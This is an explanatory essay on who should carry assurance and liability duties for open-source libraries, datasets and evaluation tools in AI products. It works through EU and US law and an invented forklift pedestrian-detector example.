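# Who should answer for the safety of open-source libraries, datasets and evaluation tools used in AI

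## Open components, the people behind them, and what an assurance duty is

An open component is software or data that anyone may download, use and change under an open licence, usually without paying. Firms that build artificial intelligence (AI) products rely on open components at nearly every stage, from collecting training data to running the finished system. Other software firms do too, and *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) cites estimates that 80% to 90% of commercial software relies on open-source code. Many of the people who write and maintain that code are volunteers, and they publish it under licences that disclaim responsibility for defects. When a product that relies on open-source code injures someone or lets an intruder into a network, people disagree about who should have found the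 fault, who should repair it and who should pay.

### Libraries, datasets and evaluation tools

A library is ready-made code that programmers reuse instead of writing their own. One common library is PyTorch, which supplies the mathematics for training neural networks. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found it in more than three quarters of 52 open language-model projects. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs, from which a model learns.

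An evaluation tool is a benchmark, test set or test program whose results people use to judge whether an AI system is good or safe enough. Developers often use these results to decide whether to release a model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes how they run test frameworks such as HELM and lm-eval-harness on a candidate model and base the decision on its scores. A fault in the tool can therefore change which version customers get, even if none of the tool's code is in the product.

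### How a product comes to contain code its maker never chose

Most libraries need other libraries. *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain* (2025) gives the standard terms: if project A uses library B, and B relies on library C, then B is a direct dependency of A and C is a transitive dependency of A. A programmer working on A types one command to install B. The installer also fetches C, then whatever C requires, and so on until nothing is missing, so the programmer may never learn C's name.

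These chains can run deep. In *PyPitfall* (2025), Mahon, Hou and Yao mapped the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python libraries, and found a package for cloud software whose 49 dependencies span 22 levels. (The only deeper chain they found, at 23 levels, appears to be a Sudoku puzzle that somebody encoded in version requirements.)

Cesarano and Monperrus measured the effect for AI. They assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, enough to fill every role from data collection to monitoring, and traced their dependencies. The projects list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies, and the total rises to 11,508 when indirect dependencies are included. The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages they depend on contain another 309 million, so developers bring in nearly four lines they did not choose for every line in the projects they selected.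 A real product would use a different and probably smaller set of projects, but the count also omits graphics drivers and anything else that package managers do not list.

Many PyPI packages depend on the upkeep of a very small number of others. Tsakpinis and colleagues modelled how an improvement or decline in the upkeep of any one of 718,750 packages would spread through more than two million dependency links. About 80% of the total effect came from 0.1% of the packages, or roughly 700. They measured upkeep by recent activity (code changes and work on reported issues over 90 days), which is only a rough guide to whether anyone would fix a serious fault.

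Datasets and models are harder to trace than software libraries, because no installer needs a list of them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier research which found that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. It recommended withdrawing the models trained on the dataset where feasible, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could list all of those models.

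### The parties, in an invented example

Suppose a firm sells a pedestrian detector for warehouse vehicles. A camera on a forklift feeds images to a trained model, and the forklift brakes when the model detects a person in its path. The firm built the detector using a numerical library that one volunteer maintains, an image dataset from a university lab, and a test program that a foundation hosts. The firm chose the dataset and the test program, but the numerical library came in as a dependency of an image-processing package.

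A student who spots a slow routine in the library and sends the volunteer a faster one is a contributor. The volunteer is the maintainer, who controls what goes into the library and when a new version comes out. People also use "maintainer" more loosely. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Sharma, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of 24 scholars and practitioners at Carnegie Mellon University, where the discussion extended the term to newcomers who will grow into the role and to the work of looking after a project's community. Control is what matters for safety, because only someone who has it can put a repair into the official version.

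The publisher is whoever makes the component available, which is the volunteer for the library and the university for the dataset. The foundation gives the test program a legal home, servers and some funding, but does not sell it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, uses the term "open-source software steward" for a body that gives sustained support of this kind to software meant for commercial use.

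People share components through package registries such as PyPI and model hubs such as Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. Mahon and colleagues note that anyone who registers and confirms an email address can publish on PyPI. The firm that sells the detector under its own name is the product maker ("manufacturer" in the CRA, "provider" in the EU's AI Act), and the logistics company that runs the forklifts is the operator. Those who write a component are upstream, and those who build on it are downstream.

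Little of the money that downstream firms earn reaches volunteer maintainers. In mid-2024 more than 400 maintainers answered a survey that Tidelift published as *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. Tidelift has an interest in that finding because it sells subscriptions to companies and passes revenue on to maintainers. But Tsakpinis and colleagues also describe maintenance work as often unpaid.

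A fault in each of the three components would cause harm in a different way. If a new release of the numerical library rounds distances wrongly, the detector places a worker two metres farther away than she is, and the forklift brakes late. Every other product that uses the same routine has the same error. If the dataset contains hardly any pictures of people crouching, the model learns to miss them, and correcting the dataset doesn't fix the detector in the warehouse until the firm retrains the model.

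The test program might skip people who are half hidden by shelving. Suppose 1,000 test images each show one person, and 100 of those people are half hidden. The detector finds 40 of the hidden people and 891 of the other 900. Its true detection rate is 93.1%, but the program reports 99%, and the firm ships a detector it would otherwise have held back.

### Security and safety

Safety concerns harm from any cause, including harm caused by an attacker, which is the concern of security. If a thief steals the volunteer's password and publishes a version of the library that copies the firm's credentials, that is a security failure. Attackers did something similar early in 2026 with a malicious release of LiteLLM, a library for AI applications. The rounding error, the missing pictures and the lenient test can cause harm without an attacker.

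The two overlap when an attacker can exploit an honest mistake. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes both malicious and accidental flaws in its account of supply-chain attacks. It also cites a rise in the count of malicious open-source packages from 929 in 2020 to 459,070 in 2024, which helps explain why security gets most of the attention. The usual checking tools reflect that emphasis by comparing a product's packages with public lists of known vulnerabilities. Those lists don't include problems such as a dataset having too few examples of crouching people.

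### Why a free download creates no supply contract

*The MIT License*, as published by the Open Source Initiative, provides software "as is", "without warranty of any kind", and excludes the authors' liability for claims that arise from its use. The *Apache 2.0 License* makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". According to the Government of Canada's *Open First Whitepaper*, most open-source licences carry a disclaimer that aims to be "as exhaustive as possible".

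A licence is a permission, and whether it is also a contract depends on the legal system. Henley, in *Jacobsen v Katzer and Kamind Associates* (2009), explains the English approach using the example of a cinema. A visitor allowed to stand in the foyer and ask when the film starts has a bare licence, because neither side has promised or paid anything. Buying a ticket makes a contract. An English court would look for an offer, an acceptance, consideration (something of value given in exchange) and an intention to create legal relations. Henley thought it would very probably find no contract in the open licence at issue in *Jacobsen*. A user with a bare licence cannot bring a claim under it against the person who granted it.

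The American court that decided *Jacobsen*, a dispute over model-railway software, appeared instead to treat the licence as a contract. It suggested that a user's compliance with the duty to disclose changes might count as consideration. Henley feared that this reasoning would expose developers to claims from dissatisfied users. Even so, a contract on those terms would normally contain the disclaimer, and a standard open licence includes no promise of repairs or a next version. The firm in the warehouse example has permission to use the volunteer's library but has not bought a supply of anything.

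Disclaimers have limits. The prevailing opinion in Germany treats free release as a gift, according to *Verantwortung für Software und Inhalte* (2025), a guide from the Prototype Fund, a German funding programme for open-source software. The giver is liable only for defects they caused deliberately or through gross negligence, or knowingly concealed. Disclaimers that exclude even this liability may be void because they conflict with the law on standard terms. A volunteer who knew about the rounding error and hid it could therefore be liable in Germany regardless of the licence's terms. If the developer charges money, the stricter rules on purchases generally apply, as ifrOSS, a German institute for open-source law, explains.

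Some maintainers object to the word "supplier". Depierre (2022), in *I am not a supplier*, sums up the disclaimer as "If you use this, I owe you nothing", and offers to become a supplier to any company that will negotiate a fair price. *Unsolved Security* (2023) compares open source to container shipping. Someone who buys a laptop with dead pixels complains to the shop or the brand, not to the shipping line.

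A maintainer may have moral obligations to users even without a contract. The essay *Unless Explicitly Specified Otherwise, Open Source Software With Users Carries Moral Obligations* (2023) argues that a maintainer may do nothing, but at minimum must not be actively hostile to users, for instance by planting a backdoor. Sharma and colleagues report a slightly more demanding view from their workshop, that users may expect a component to be usable to some degree despite the disclaimer. For example, users should at least be able to change a default password.

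### Four duties that the debate runs together

An assurance duty is an obligation to produce evidence that a component is fit for a use, and to keep that evidence up to date as the component changes. It includes checking, documenting and repairing the component. Paying for harm is a separate obligation, though people who argue about "responsibility" for open components often confuse these obligations with one another.

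Before release, the volunteer can test whether the library computes correct numbers, but only the firm can test whether a forklift using that library stops in time, since the volunteer may not even know that the forklift exists.

Documenting a component means stating what it contains, where it came from and what is known to be wrong with it. The Prototype Fund advises publishers to describe known defects and, as far as possible, to list the other components they used. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. For the image dataset, a useful document would record who appears in the pictures and in what postures, which the university lab can establish far more easily than anyone downstream.

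Repairing and warning start after release and require more than one party. The maintainer has to publish a corrected version and tell people about it, and everyone downstream has to adopt it. Mahon and colleagues show how adoption fails. If a known vulnerability affects every version of a library that a package will accept, every successful installation brings in the flaw, and an upstream repair makes no difference until someone changes the package's requirements. If only some of the accepted versions are vulnerable, the outcome depends on which version the installer picks or finds already in place.

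Among 378,573 packages, 4,655 were in the first position and 141,044 in the second, although the researchers checked only 67 known vulnerabilities. AI projects do no better. Liu and colleagues found that 75.8% of the language-model projects with a dependency file included at least one vulnerable version. Only 17.3% of all the projects had accepted a code change to address a vulnerability. An attacker may not be able to exploit a vulnerable version listed in the file, since the project may never call the faulty routine.

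Liability is the obligation to pay compensation or a fine when someone breaches a duty or when damage results. It can fall on a party that did none of the checking. A court might order the firm to compensate a worker injured because of the volunteer's rounding error, even if no test the firm could reasonably have run would have exposed it. It is also coherent to believe that the volunteer ought to warn users about a known error but should never owe them money.

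There are four main views on who should carry these duties. Some hold that product makers should answer for every component in what they sell, because they chose the components and earn the revenue. Others place duties on a component's publisher, because the publisher knows it best and can fix it once for everyone. A third group wants foundations, registries and hubs to share the duties, because so many components pass through so few of them. A fourth wants governments and large users to pay for the work, because they benefit from it and unpaid volunteers cannot be expected to do it.

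## The case that the product maker answers for every component

The firm that sells the pedestrian detector decided that a neural network should control a forklift's brakes. It chose, directly or indirectly, the software the network runs on, and it set the price. The volunteer, the university and the foundation had no part in those decisions. That is the main reason to think the firm should answer for everything inside the detector.

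### Knowledge, choice and money

Whether a component is safe enough depends on what it is used for. Suppose the forklift travels at 3 metres per second, the system takes half a second to react, and the brakes then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The forklift covers 1.5 metres before the brakes act and 2.25 metres while braking, or 3.75 metres in all. The firm sets it to brake for anyone within 4.5 metres, which leaves 75 centimetres to spare.

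Nobody gets hurt if the library overestimates distances by 10 centimetres, but if it overestimates them by two metres, the system reacts only when the worker is 2.5 metres away, and the forklift hits her at about 2.2 metres per second. The same two-metre error would hardly matter in a program that sorts holiday photographs by how far away the mountains are. Only the firm, not the volunteer, has the figures needed to tell a harmless error from a lethal one.

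The firm can also act on what it knows by using a different library, staying on an old version, adding a second sensor or dropping the product. Under an open licence, the volunteer can't even stop the firm from using the library.

The argument about money draws on *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that gives them a reason to avoid it. Some accidents will happen anyway, and a seller can spread their cost. If the firm has 2,000 detectors in use and they cause one injury a year costing €400,000, it can cover that cost by earning an extra €200 a year from each detector. An insurer can price the risk because the firm knows how many detectors it has sold and where they run. The volunteer has no sales to spread the cost over, and no insurer could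 quote a premium for a library when nobody knows which products contain it.

The rule is also simpler for the injured worker, who can claim against the company whose name is on the detector without having to find out which of several thousand packages was defective and who wrote it.

Maintainers reach the same conclusion by appealing to fairness. Depierre, who refuses to be called a supplier, is in effect arguing that a company can't place an obligation on someone by choosing to use their gift. Open-source groups made this argument while the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act. They asked that "any compliance burden be placed on the downstream commercial adopters", according to a passage quoted in *Can the open source community save Europe from the Cyber Resilience Act*, published by Sonatype, which sells tools for checking components. The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI,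 asked for a clear exemption for public repositories.

The two arguments lead to different conclusions about rich publishers. A large technology company that gives away a library could afford to test it once for everyone, so the cost argument might well give it duties. The maintainers' argument implies that the company owes nothing for a gift, however rich it is. EU law mostly matches the maintainers' argument, because its main test is whether somebody supplies the software commercially.

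### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of the maker

The CRA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes the manufacturer responsible for the security of the whole product. Article 13(5) requires the manufacturer to exercise due diligence so that third-party components "do not compromise the cybersecurity of the product". This duty expressly covers free software that nobody has supplied commercially.

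Recital 34 (a recital explains a law but doesn't itself impose duties) lists four checks. A manufacturer can check whether the component carries the CE marking, which declares conformity with EU rules. It can also look at the component's history of security updates, search public vulnerability databases, or run its own tests. It should do "one or more" of these, depending on the risk. The volunteer's library won't have a CE marking under the CRA, so the detector firm has to choose from the other three. For a low-risk component, a look at the update history might be enough.

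The European Commission's March 2026 draft of the guidance the CRA required it to write, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, describes a more demanding process. Manufacturers first work out what the product needs from each component, then verify that the component provides it. If the detector relies on a library to encrypt its connection to the warehouse network, the firm has to identify that need and obtain evidence, from documents or its own tests, that the encryption works. The draft also rules out passing responsibility for security to users or third parties.

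When a manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, Article 13(6) requires it to tell whoever maintains the component and to deal with the problem in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share the fix with the maintainer. These duties cover every integrated component and last for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If the volunteer stops maintaining the library in the second year, the firm must keep handling the library's vulnerabilities in the detectors it has sold.

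Most of this applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report attacks under Article 14 since 11 September 2026. That includes attacks on products already on the market, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) explains. Suppose the firm learns at noon on Monday that attackers are exploiting a security flaw in the detector. It must send an early warning by noon on Tuesday, a fuller notification by noon on Thursday, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It sends these reports to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

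A flaw in a widely used library could in principle set off thousands of identical reports. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance limits this by requiring a manufacturer to report an exploited flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. In other cases reporting to the authorities is voluntary, though the manufacturer must still handle the flaw and tell the maintainer. The reporting duty continues after the support period ends.

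Article 64 sets the maximum fine for breaching the essential security requirements at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Cyber Resilience Act* by the software company noze. A manufacturer with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €50 million. For one with a turnover of €40 million, 2.5% would be only €1 million, so the €15 million maximum applies. Micro and small enterprises pay no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. The reporting duty took effect before the fines, so it applies without them for its first 15 months.

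### When free software counts as commercial

Much depends on who counts as a manufacturer. The first draft of the CRA left open-source projects in serious legal uncertainty, according to GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers*. The final text and the guidance of 27 July 2026 remove much of that uncertainty. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but Jones Day expects the authorities enforcing the CRA to look to it.

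Under the guidance, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises it, the person responsible for a piece of free software is whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. The student who sent the volunteer a faster routine is therefore not responsible. The March draft adds that technical permission to change the code does not make someone responsible either, which protects helpers who can edit a project but don't run it.

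The next test is whether the responsible person has "placed the software on the market", which means supplying it for the first time in the EU as part of a commercial activity. The activity counts as commercial if the person charges for the software, uses it to sell other products or services, or requires users to hand over personal data for purposes such as advertising. Publishing the software free of charge doesn't make the activity commercial, and neither does offering optional training or support.

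Donations worried maintainers because recital 15 describes accepting more than a project costs as a possible sign of commercial activity. The draft guidance is more lenient and allows a donation link even when donations exceed costs, unless the donation works as a price. In one of its examples, a publisher who shares the source code with everyone but guarantees security fixes only to donors counts as a manufacturer.

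In another of the draft's examples, very close to the warehouse case, an individual publishes a library on a package registry with a link for donations, and a manufacturer downloads it and builds it into a product. The developer and the registry have no duties under the CRA, but the manufacturer must exercise due diligence.

The draft is almost as lenient with companies that give software away. In one example, a company publishes a free library for building user interfaces and also uses it in its own paid products. The company counts as the library's steward rather than its manufacturer, with much lighter duties. Manufacturers that use the library aren't responsible for its individual compliance either, even if they contribute code to it. Nobody has to certify the library itself, and the full requirements apply only to the products that contain it.

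The CRA excludes medical devices, road vehicles that need type approval, and certified aviation products, because each has its own cybersecurity rules. It also generally excludes software that runs remotely and that people use through a browser, unless the software supports a function of another product. Many AI products are delivered through a browser. Article 13(5) requires a firm that sells a chatbot as a downloadable program to check the libraries behind it, but may impose no such duty if the firm sells the same chatbot as a website.

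### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and has two open-source exemptions. Article 2(12) exempts whole AI systems released under open licences, unless someone puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. The exemption for libraries and other components is in Article 25(4), which covers the supply chain of high-risk systems.

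The Act treats software for ranking job applicants as high-risk. If a firm that sells such software buys a component from another company, the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, added AI models to the supplies that need such an agreement. The amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, still exempts anyone who makes "tools, services, processes, or components" available to the public under an open licence. The firm can therefore use an open-source text-processing library without an agreement, but it must still meet the Act's requirements and has no right to the maintainer's help.

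General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, don't get this exemption even when they are open. A firm that builds its ranking software on an open language model needs a written agreement with the model's supplier. That could be awkward, since the firm may have downloaded the model from a hub without ever dealing with the company that trained it.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers a free model with a narrow purpose, such as one that only detects pedestrians. The amended paragraph names models separately from components in its list of who needs an agreement, but the exemption mentions only components. The exemption probably still covers narrow models, because it excludes general-purpose models from "components", and that exclusion would be unnecessary if models were not components.

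Any help from the people the law exempts is voluntary. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages developers of open components to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short standard descriptions of a model or dataset.

### The Product Liability Directive

The CRA and the AI Act mainly set out what firms must do before and after a sale, and regulators enforce them. A different law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products, covers compensation for injured people. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that member states had to pass by that date. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable, so the victim must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them but need not show that the manufacturer was careless.

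Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under Recital 15, if a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the victim can hold that manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect in the software, but not the person who wrote it. This is the closest any EU rule comes to a plain statement that the product maker answers for every component.

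The manufacturer can't pass the loss back to the volunteer, whose licence disclaims liability. Nor does the directive let the manufacturer use a similar disclaimer against the injured worker. The manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, though member states may restrict this defence. It depends on what anyone could have known, so a manufacturer can't rely on having been too small or too busy to test.

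### The warehouse detector under these laws

The detector is safety equipment for a machine, and the rules for AI in machinery changed in 2026. An annex to the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk rules can apply directly to products under Section A laws, such as toys and lifts, but only a few of its articles apply to products under Section B laws, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes*, the aim was to spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act.

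The detector therefore comes mainly under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027. The regulation covers software that works as a safety component, as the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* points out, and has special rules for "self-evolving" systems. A model that the firm trains once and freezes before sale may not count as self-evolving.

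The Commission still has to write the AI requirements for machinery, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks against current technical standards and the state of science and technology. The written agreements required by Article 25(4) no longer apply directly to the detector, and they would not have bound the volunteer even before the change.

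Suppose first that the numerical library fails. If a thief steals the volunteer's password and publishes a malicious version, the CRA applies in full, and the firm has to remove the malicious code from its detectors and, if attackers have exploited it there, report to the authorities and warn customers. If the library rounds distances wrongly, the CRA probably doesn't apply, because it defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The Machinery Regulation does apply, because a wrong distance is an obvious hazard in a braking system and the firm has to assess it. The injured worker can claim from the firm under the Product Liability Directive, but the volunteer owes nothing under any of these laws.

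If the fault lies in the dataset, it reaches the worker through a model that the firm trained. A detector that misses crouching people is a defective product, whatever the reason, so the firm again has to deal with the hazard and compensate her. The university has a strong defence because the directive doesn't count information as a product. The CRA adds little, since missing photographs are not a security flaw and lawyers can dispute whether a dataset is a component.

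The test program isn't part of the detector, so the firm has no duty under Article 13(5) to check it. But the program's misleading score of 99% doesn't help the firm defend a claim for compensation. The court will ask whether the detector was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and it was not if it missed 60 of every 100 half-hidden people. The score could matter in an ordinary negligence case, where the firm might argue that it was reasonable to rely on a respected test. The foundation may have a steward's duties for the security of its program, but those don't include making the scores accurate.

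In all three cases the worker's claim under the directive is against the firm. If the forklift also wrecks the logistics company's shelving, the directive doesn't cover that damage, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. The logistics company would have to rely on its contract with the firm or on general liability law.

### The United States

American policy was heading in the same direction in 2023, when the Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* proposed making companies liable for selling insecure software. The strategy expressly opposed putting the burden on users, or on the open-source developer whose component ends up in a commercial product. The administration wanted Congress to pass a law that would stop powerful vendors from disclaiming all liability by contract, while protecting firms that could show they had developed their software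 securely. Congress had not passed such a law when the administration left office in January 2025.

Part of the idea remained for a while in federal purchasing, where suppliers had to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew that general requirement and left each agency to decide what assurance to ask for. The Trump administration's own cyber strategy followed in March and put more weight on reducing regulatory burdens. An American worker injured by the detector would rely mostly on state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

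### The same check many times over

Critics say this arrangement wastes effort. If 500 manufacturers use the volunteer's library and each spends 40 hours examining it, they spend 20,000 hours in total, when a single thorough review of 400 hours might find more faults. None of them controls the official version. The licence lets a manufacturer correct its own copy, but it then has to reapply the correction to every new release, and the other 499 products still have the fault.

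Each manufacturer also has little reason to pay for the shared review, because its competitors would benefit without contributing. Nesbitt (2026) argues in *The CRA is not about open source* that the CRA doesn't change this, since a manufacturer can complete its due diligence without supporting the project it depends on.

Defenders of the maker's duty can answer that much of the work isn't duplicated. A test of whether a forklift stops in time is useful only to the firm that makes the detector, and no review of the library could replace it. Other work is common to every firm, but a firm can answer for a component without examining it itself. Nesbitt notes that companies such as Red Hat and Chainguard already sell checked and supported versions of open software, so many manufacturers can share the cost of one review by buying from the same seller.

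The duty to share fixes is meant to solve the problem of repair. Under Article 13(6), the first manufacturer to write a fix has to offer it to the maintainer, who can then publish it for everyone. According to the draft guidance Huehn quotes in *Answers to questions about upstreaming patches*, the manufacturer should offer the fix on terms compatible with the component's licence. It doesn't have to ensure that the maintainer accepts the fix, and the maintainer may prefer to solve the problem differently.

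This helps only if someone upstream has time to review what manufacturers send. Five hundred manufacturers with the same legal duty could overwhelm a volunteer with reports, which may be why the final guidance excuses a manufacturer that can confirm the maintainer already knows about the flaw. A manufacturer also doesn't have to report upstream if the component has no maintainer, or if the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions or fixes. In those cases, other products that use the component may not get the fix.

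In a talk on the CRA that LWN reported, Marta Rybczyńska said that companies might treat the law as paperwork and calculate their chances of being caught, or that developers might use it to persuade companies to adopt practices that engineers have always wanted.

The answer about sharing fixes is much weaker for safety than for security. Article 13(6) covers vulnerabilities, and the rounding error probably isn't one. A firm that finds the error, fixes its own copy and tells nobody has probably complied with the CRA, while every other product that uses the routine keeps measuring distances wrongly.

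## The case that those who publish a component owe duties for it

A correction to the official version of a volunteer's library can reach every firm that uses it, but a firm that corrects its own copy helps only its own customers. Some lawyers and security researchers therefore think that whoever publishes a component should owe duties for it, even if they give it away.

### Whether a gift excuses the giver

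Choi (2025), who teaches law at the University of Colorado, makes the fullest legal case in *Tainted Source Code*. Choi wants negligence law to cover donated code, so that people who publish code would have to pay for harm they carelessly cause.

Maintainers often know better than anyone else how their code works and breaks, and firms can't easily catch up because the code keeps changing. According to a Sonatype report that Choi cites, the average Java application has 148 dependencies, which change about 1,500 times a year. At one hour per change, a single application would take up most of an employee's working year.

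Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a company that sells a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the company took a substantial part in building it into the final product. Some scholars would hold the component maker responsible when it has more expertise than the assembler and is better placed to find or correct the fault. Volunteers who publish components would often meet both conditions, but these rules are for businesses. To cover people who give their work away, Choi turns to the law on donated food and blood.

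American charities once had a general defence against injury claims. Massachusetts adopted it in 1876 and about forty states came to accept it, but most of them abandoned it from the 1940s on, partly because charities could by then buy liability insurance. When legislators later worried that lawsuits would discourage gifts of food, they protected donors only in part. A federal law, the Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act of 1996, protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or cause harm intentionally. Almost all states have comparable laws on blood. A patient who catches hepatitis from a transfusion can claim only by showing that somebody was at fault, such as a careless blood bank.

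This history supports Choi's claim that a gift can carry duties, but it also suggests that fear of liability can discourage giving. Walmart had declined to donate food because it feared liability, which helped persuade Congress to pass the 1996 law. Yet a review ten years later found no documented lawsuit against a food donor, before or after the law. If a large company held back over a risk that had apparently never materialised, a volunteer without a lawyer might too.

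The blood cases show the danger of protecting donors and suppliers too much. A cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma existed by the late 1960s, but blood companies didn't commonly use it until the early 1980s. One scholar whom Choi cites argues that the laws shielding the industry slowed the adoption of safer techniques.

Choi's position is unusual. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reviewed the literature on software liability. Choi acknowledges that none of the articles it covered endorsed making open-source developers liable.

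Some security researchers defend a much narrower duty. In *Questioning the Conventional Wisdom on Liability and Open Source Software*, Meyers and Gibert (2024) suggest that developers who knowingly distribute malicious code should perhaps be liable despite the licence's disclaimer. They give the example of event-stream, a package with more than two million downloads a week. In 2018, users discovered that it was stealing account details from Bitcoin wallets. Meyers and Gibert knew of no legal case against anyone linked to such a package.

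Meyers and Gibert also question whether firms that are liable for their components would pay to improve them. Firms might instead write more of their own code, or limit their programmers to an approved list of components. Both work for Chainguard, which sells vetted components and would gain from such lists. But if Meyers and Gibert are right, a duty on product makers alone may do little to get the volunteer's library repaired.

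In *Datasheets for Datasets*, a well-known proposal, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators to document what their data contains, how they collected it and which uses it suits. Choi's argument about negligence also applies in principle to open data and open AI models.

### Everyone, companies only, or in proportion to use

Choi would place the duty on everyone who maintains or contributes code, but would hold them to a lenient standard. Suppose the volunteer tested the distance routine on a few examples and missed the ones that fail. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could decide a reasonable person would have tested more. Under professional negligence, it would have to compare the volunteer's testing with what programmers customarily do. Under gross negligence, the volunteer would probably be liable only for something much worse, such as releasing the routine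 without ever running it. Choi thinks either professional or gross negligence would suit donated code better than the ordinary standard.

Even a lenient duty on everyone who publishes a component would fall largely on individuals. By one count Choi cites, about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have a single maintainer.

A duty on companies only would avoid this. APELL's *Europe's Open Source Industry's Statement on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), from an association of open-source businesses, accepts that for-profit software providers have a responsibility for security. A large company may give a library away to attract customers to a paid service, and it has staff who could test the library. It is hard to see why this company should owe less than a small firm that sells a similar library for €50.

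Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openness in AI is a means to other ends, such as safety and innovation, and can help or harm them depending on what somebody opens and why. This is their reply to the usual view that the law should encourage openness. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi argues that liability for open AI models should not depend on their openness. EU law moves slightly in this direction by treating general-purpose models more strictly than other open components, but the CRA can leave a company that gives away a library with only the light duties of a steward.

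Duties could also grow with use. Ohm (2018), writing about large digital platforms, argues that their power and capacity for harm grow faster than their size, so the law should demand disproportionately more care from the largest. A platform with ten times the users would owe more than ten times the care. McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, add that scale can create new kinds of harm as well as more of the same harm. If every firm uses the volunteer's library, switching to a competitor's detector after an accident doesn't help a logistics company, as it could if only one firm used the library.

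Ohm's rule suits platforms because their income tends to grow with their users, whereas a volunteer's doesn't. If a library with 1,000 users needed ten hours of checking a year, the rule would require more than 1,000 hours for 100,000 users, which is over half of a full-time job. The duty would also grow because of other people's decisions to use the library, which is what Depierre objects to.

Choi suggests a milder version in which hosting platforms require extra maintainers only once a project becomes critical, since requiring them for every new project would be too much to ask. Any such rule needs a measure of use. The volunteer can count a library's downloads but not the products that contain it, and one automated build system may download it thousands of times.

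### The 2022 proposal and the protest against it

The EU came close to imposing duties on many publishers when the European Commission proposed the CRA in September 2022. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)454* (2022) said that widespread vulnerabilities and inconsistent security updates created costs for users and society. Recital 10 of the proposal, as reproduced by noze, exempted free software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". But it described commercial activity so broadly that charging for technical support could count.

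Suppose the volunteer charged one firm €500 a year to answer questions about the library. Under the proposal, that might have made the volunteer a manufacturer, who would have had to certify that the library met the CRA's security requirements. The Internet Society's *The EU's Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (2022) pointed out that some kinds of software would also have needed an outside assessment. Aertsen criticised the proposal on behalf of NLnet Labs, a Dutch developer of internet software, in *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act*, and warned on a mailing list that it created a new barrier for volunteers starting to earn some income from their work.

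In *The CRA and Open Source Software*, OpenForum Europe welcomed the exemption but thought it would not achieve its purpose as drafted. The Eclipse Foundation, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), APELL and two other open-source organisations supported the paper.

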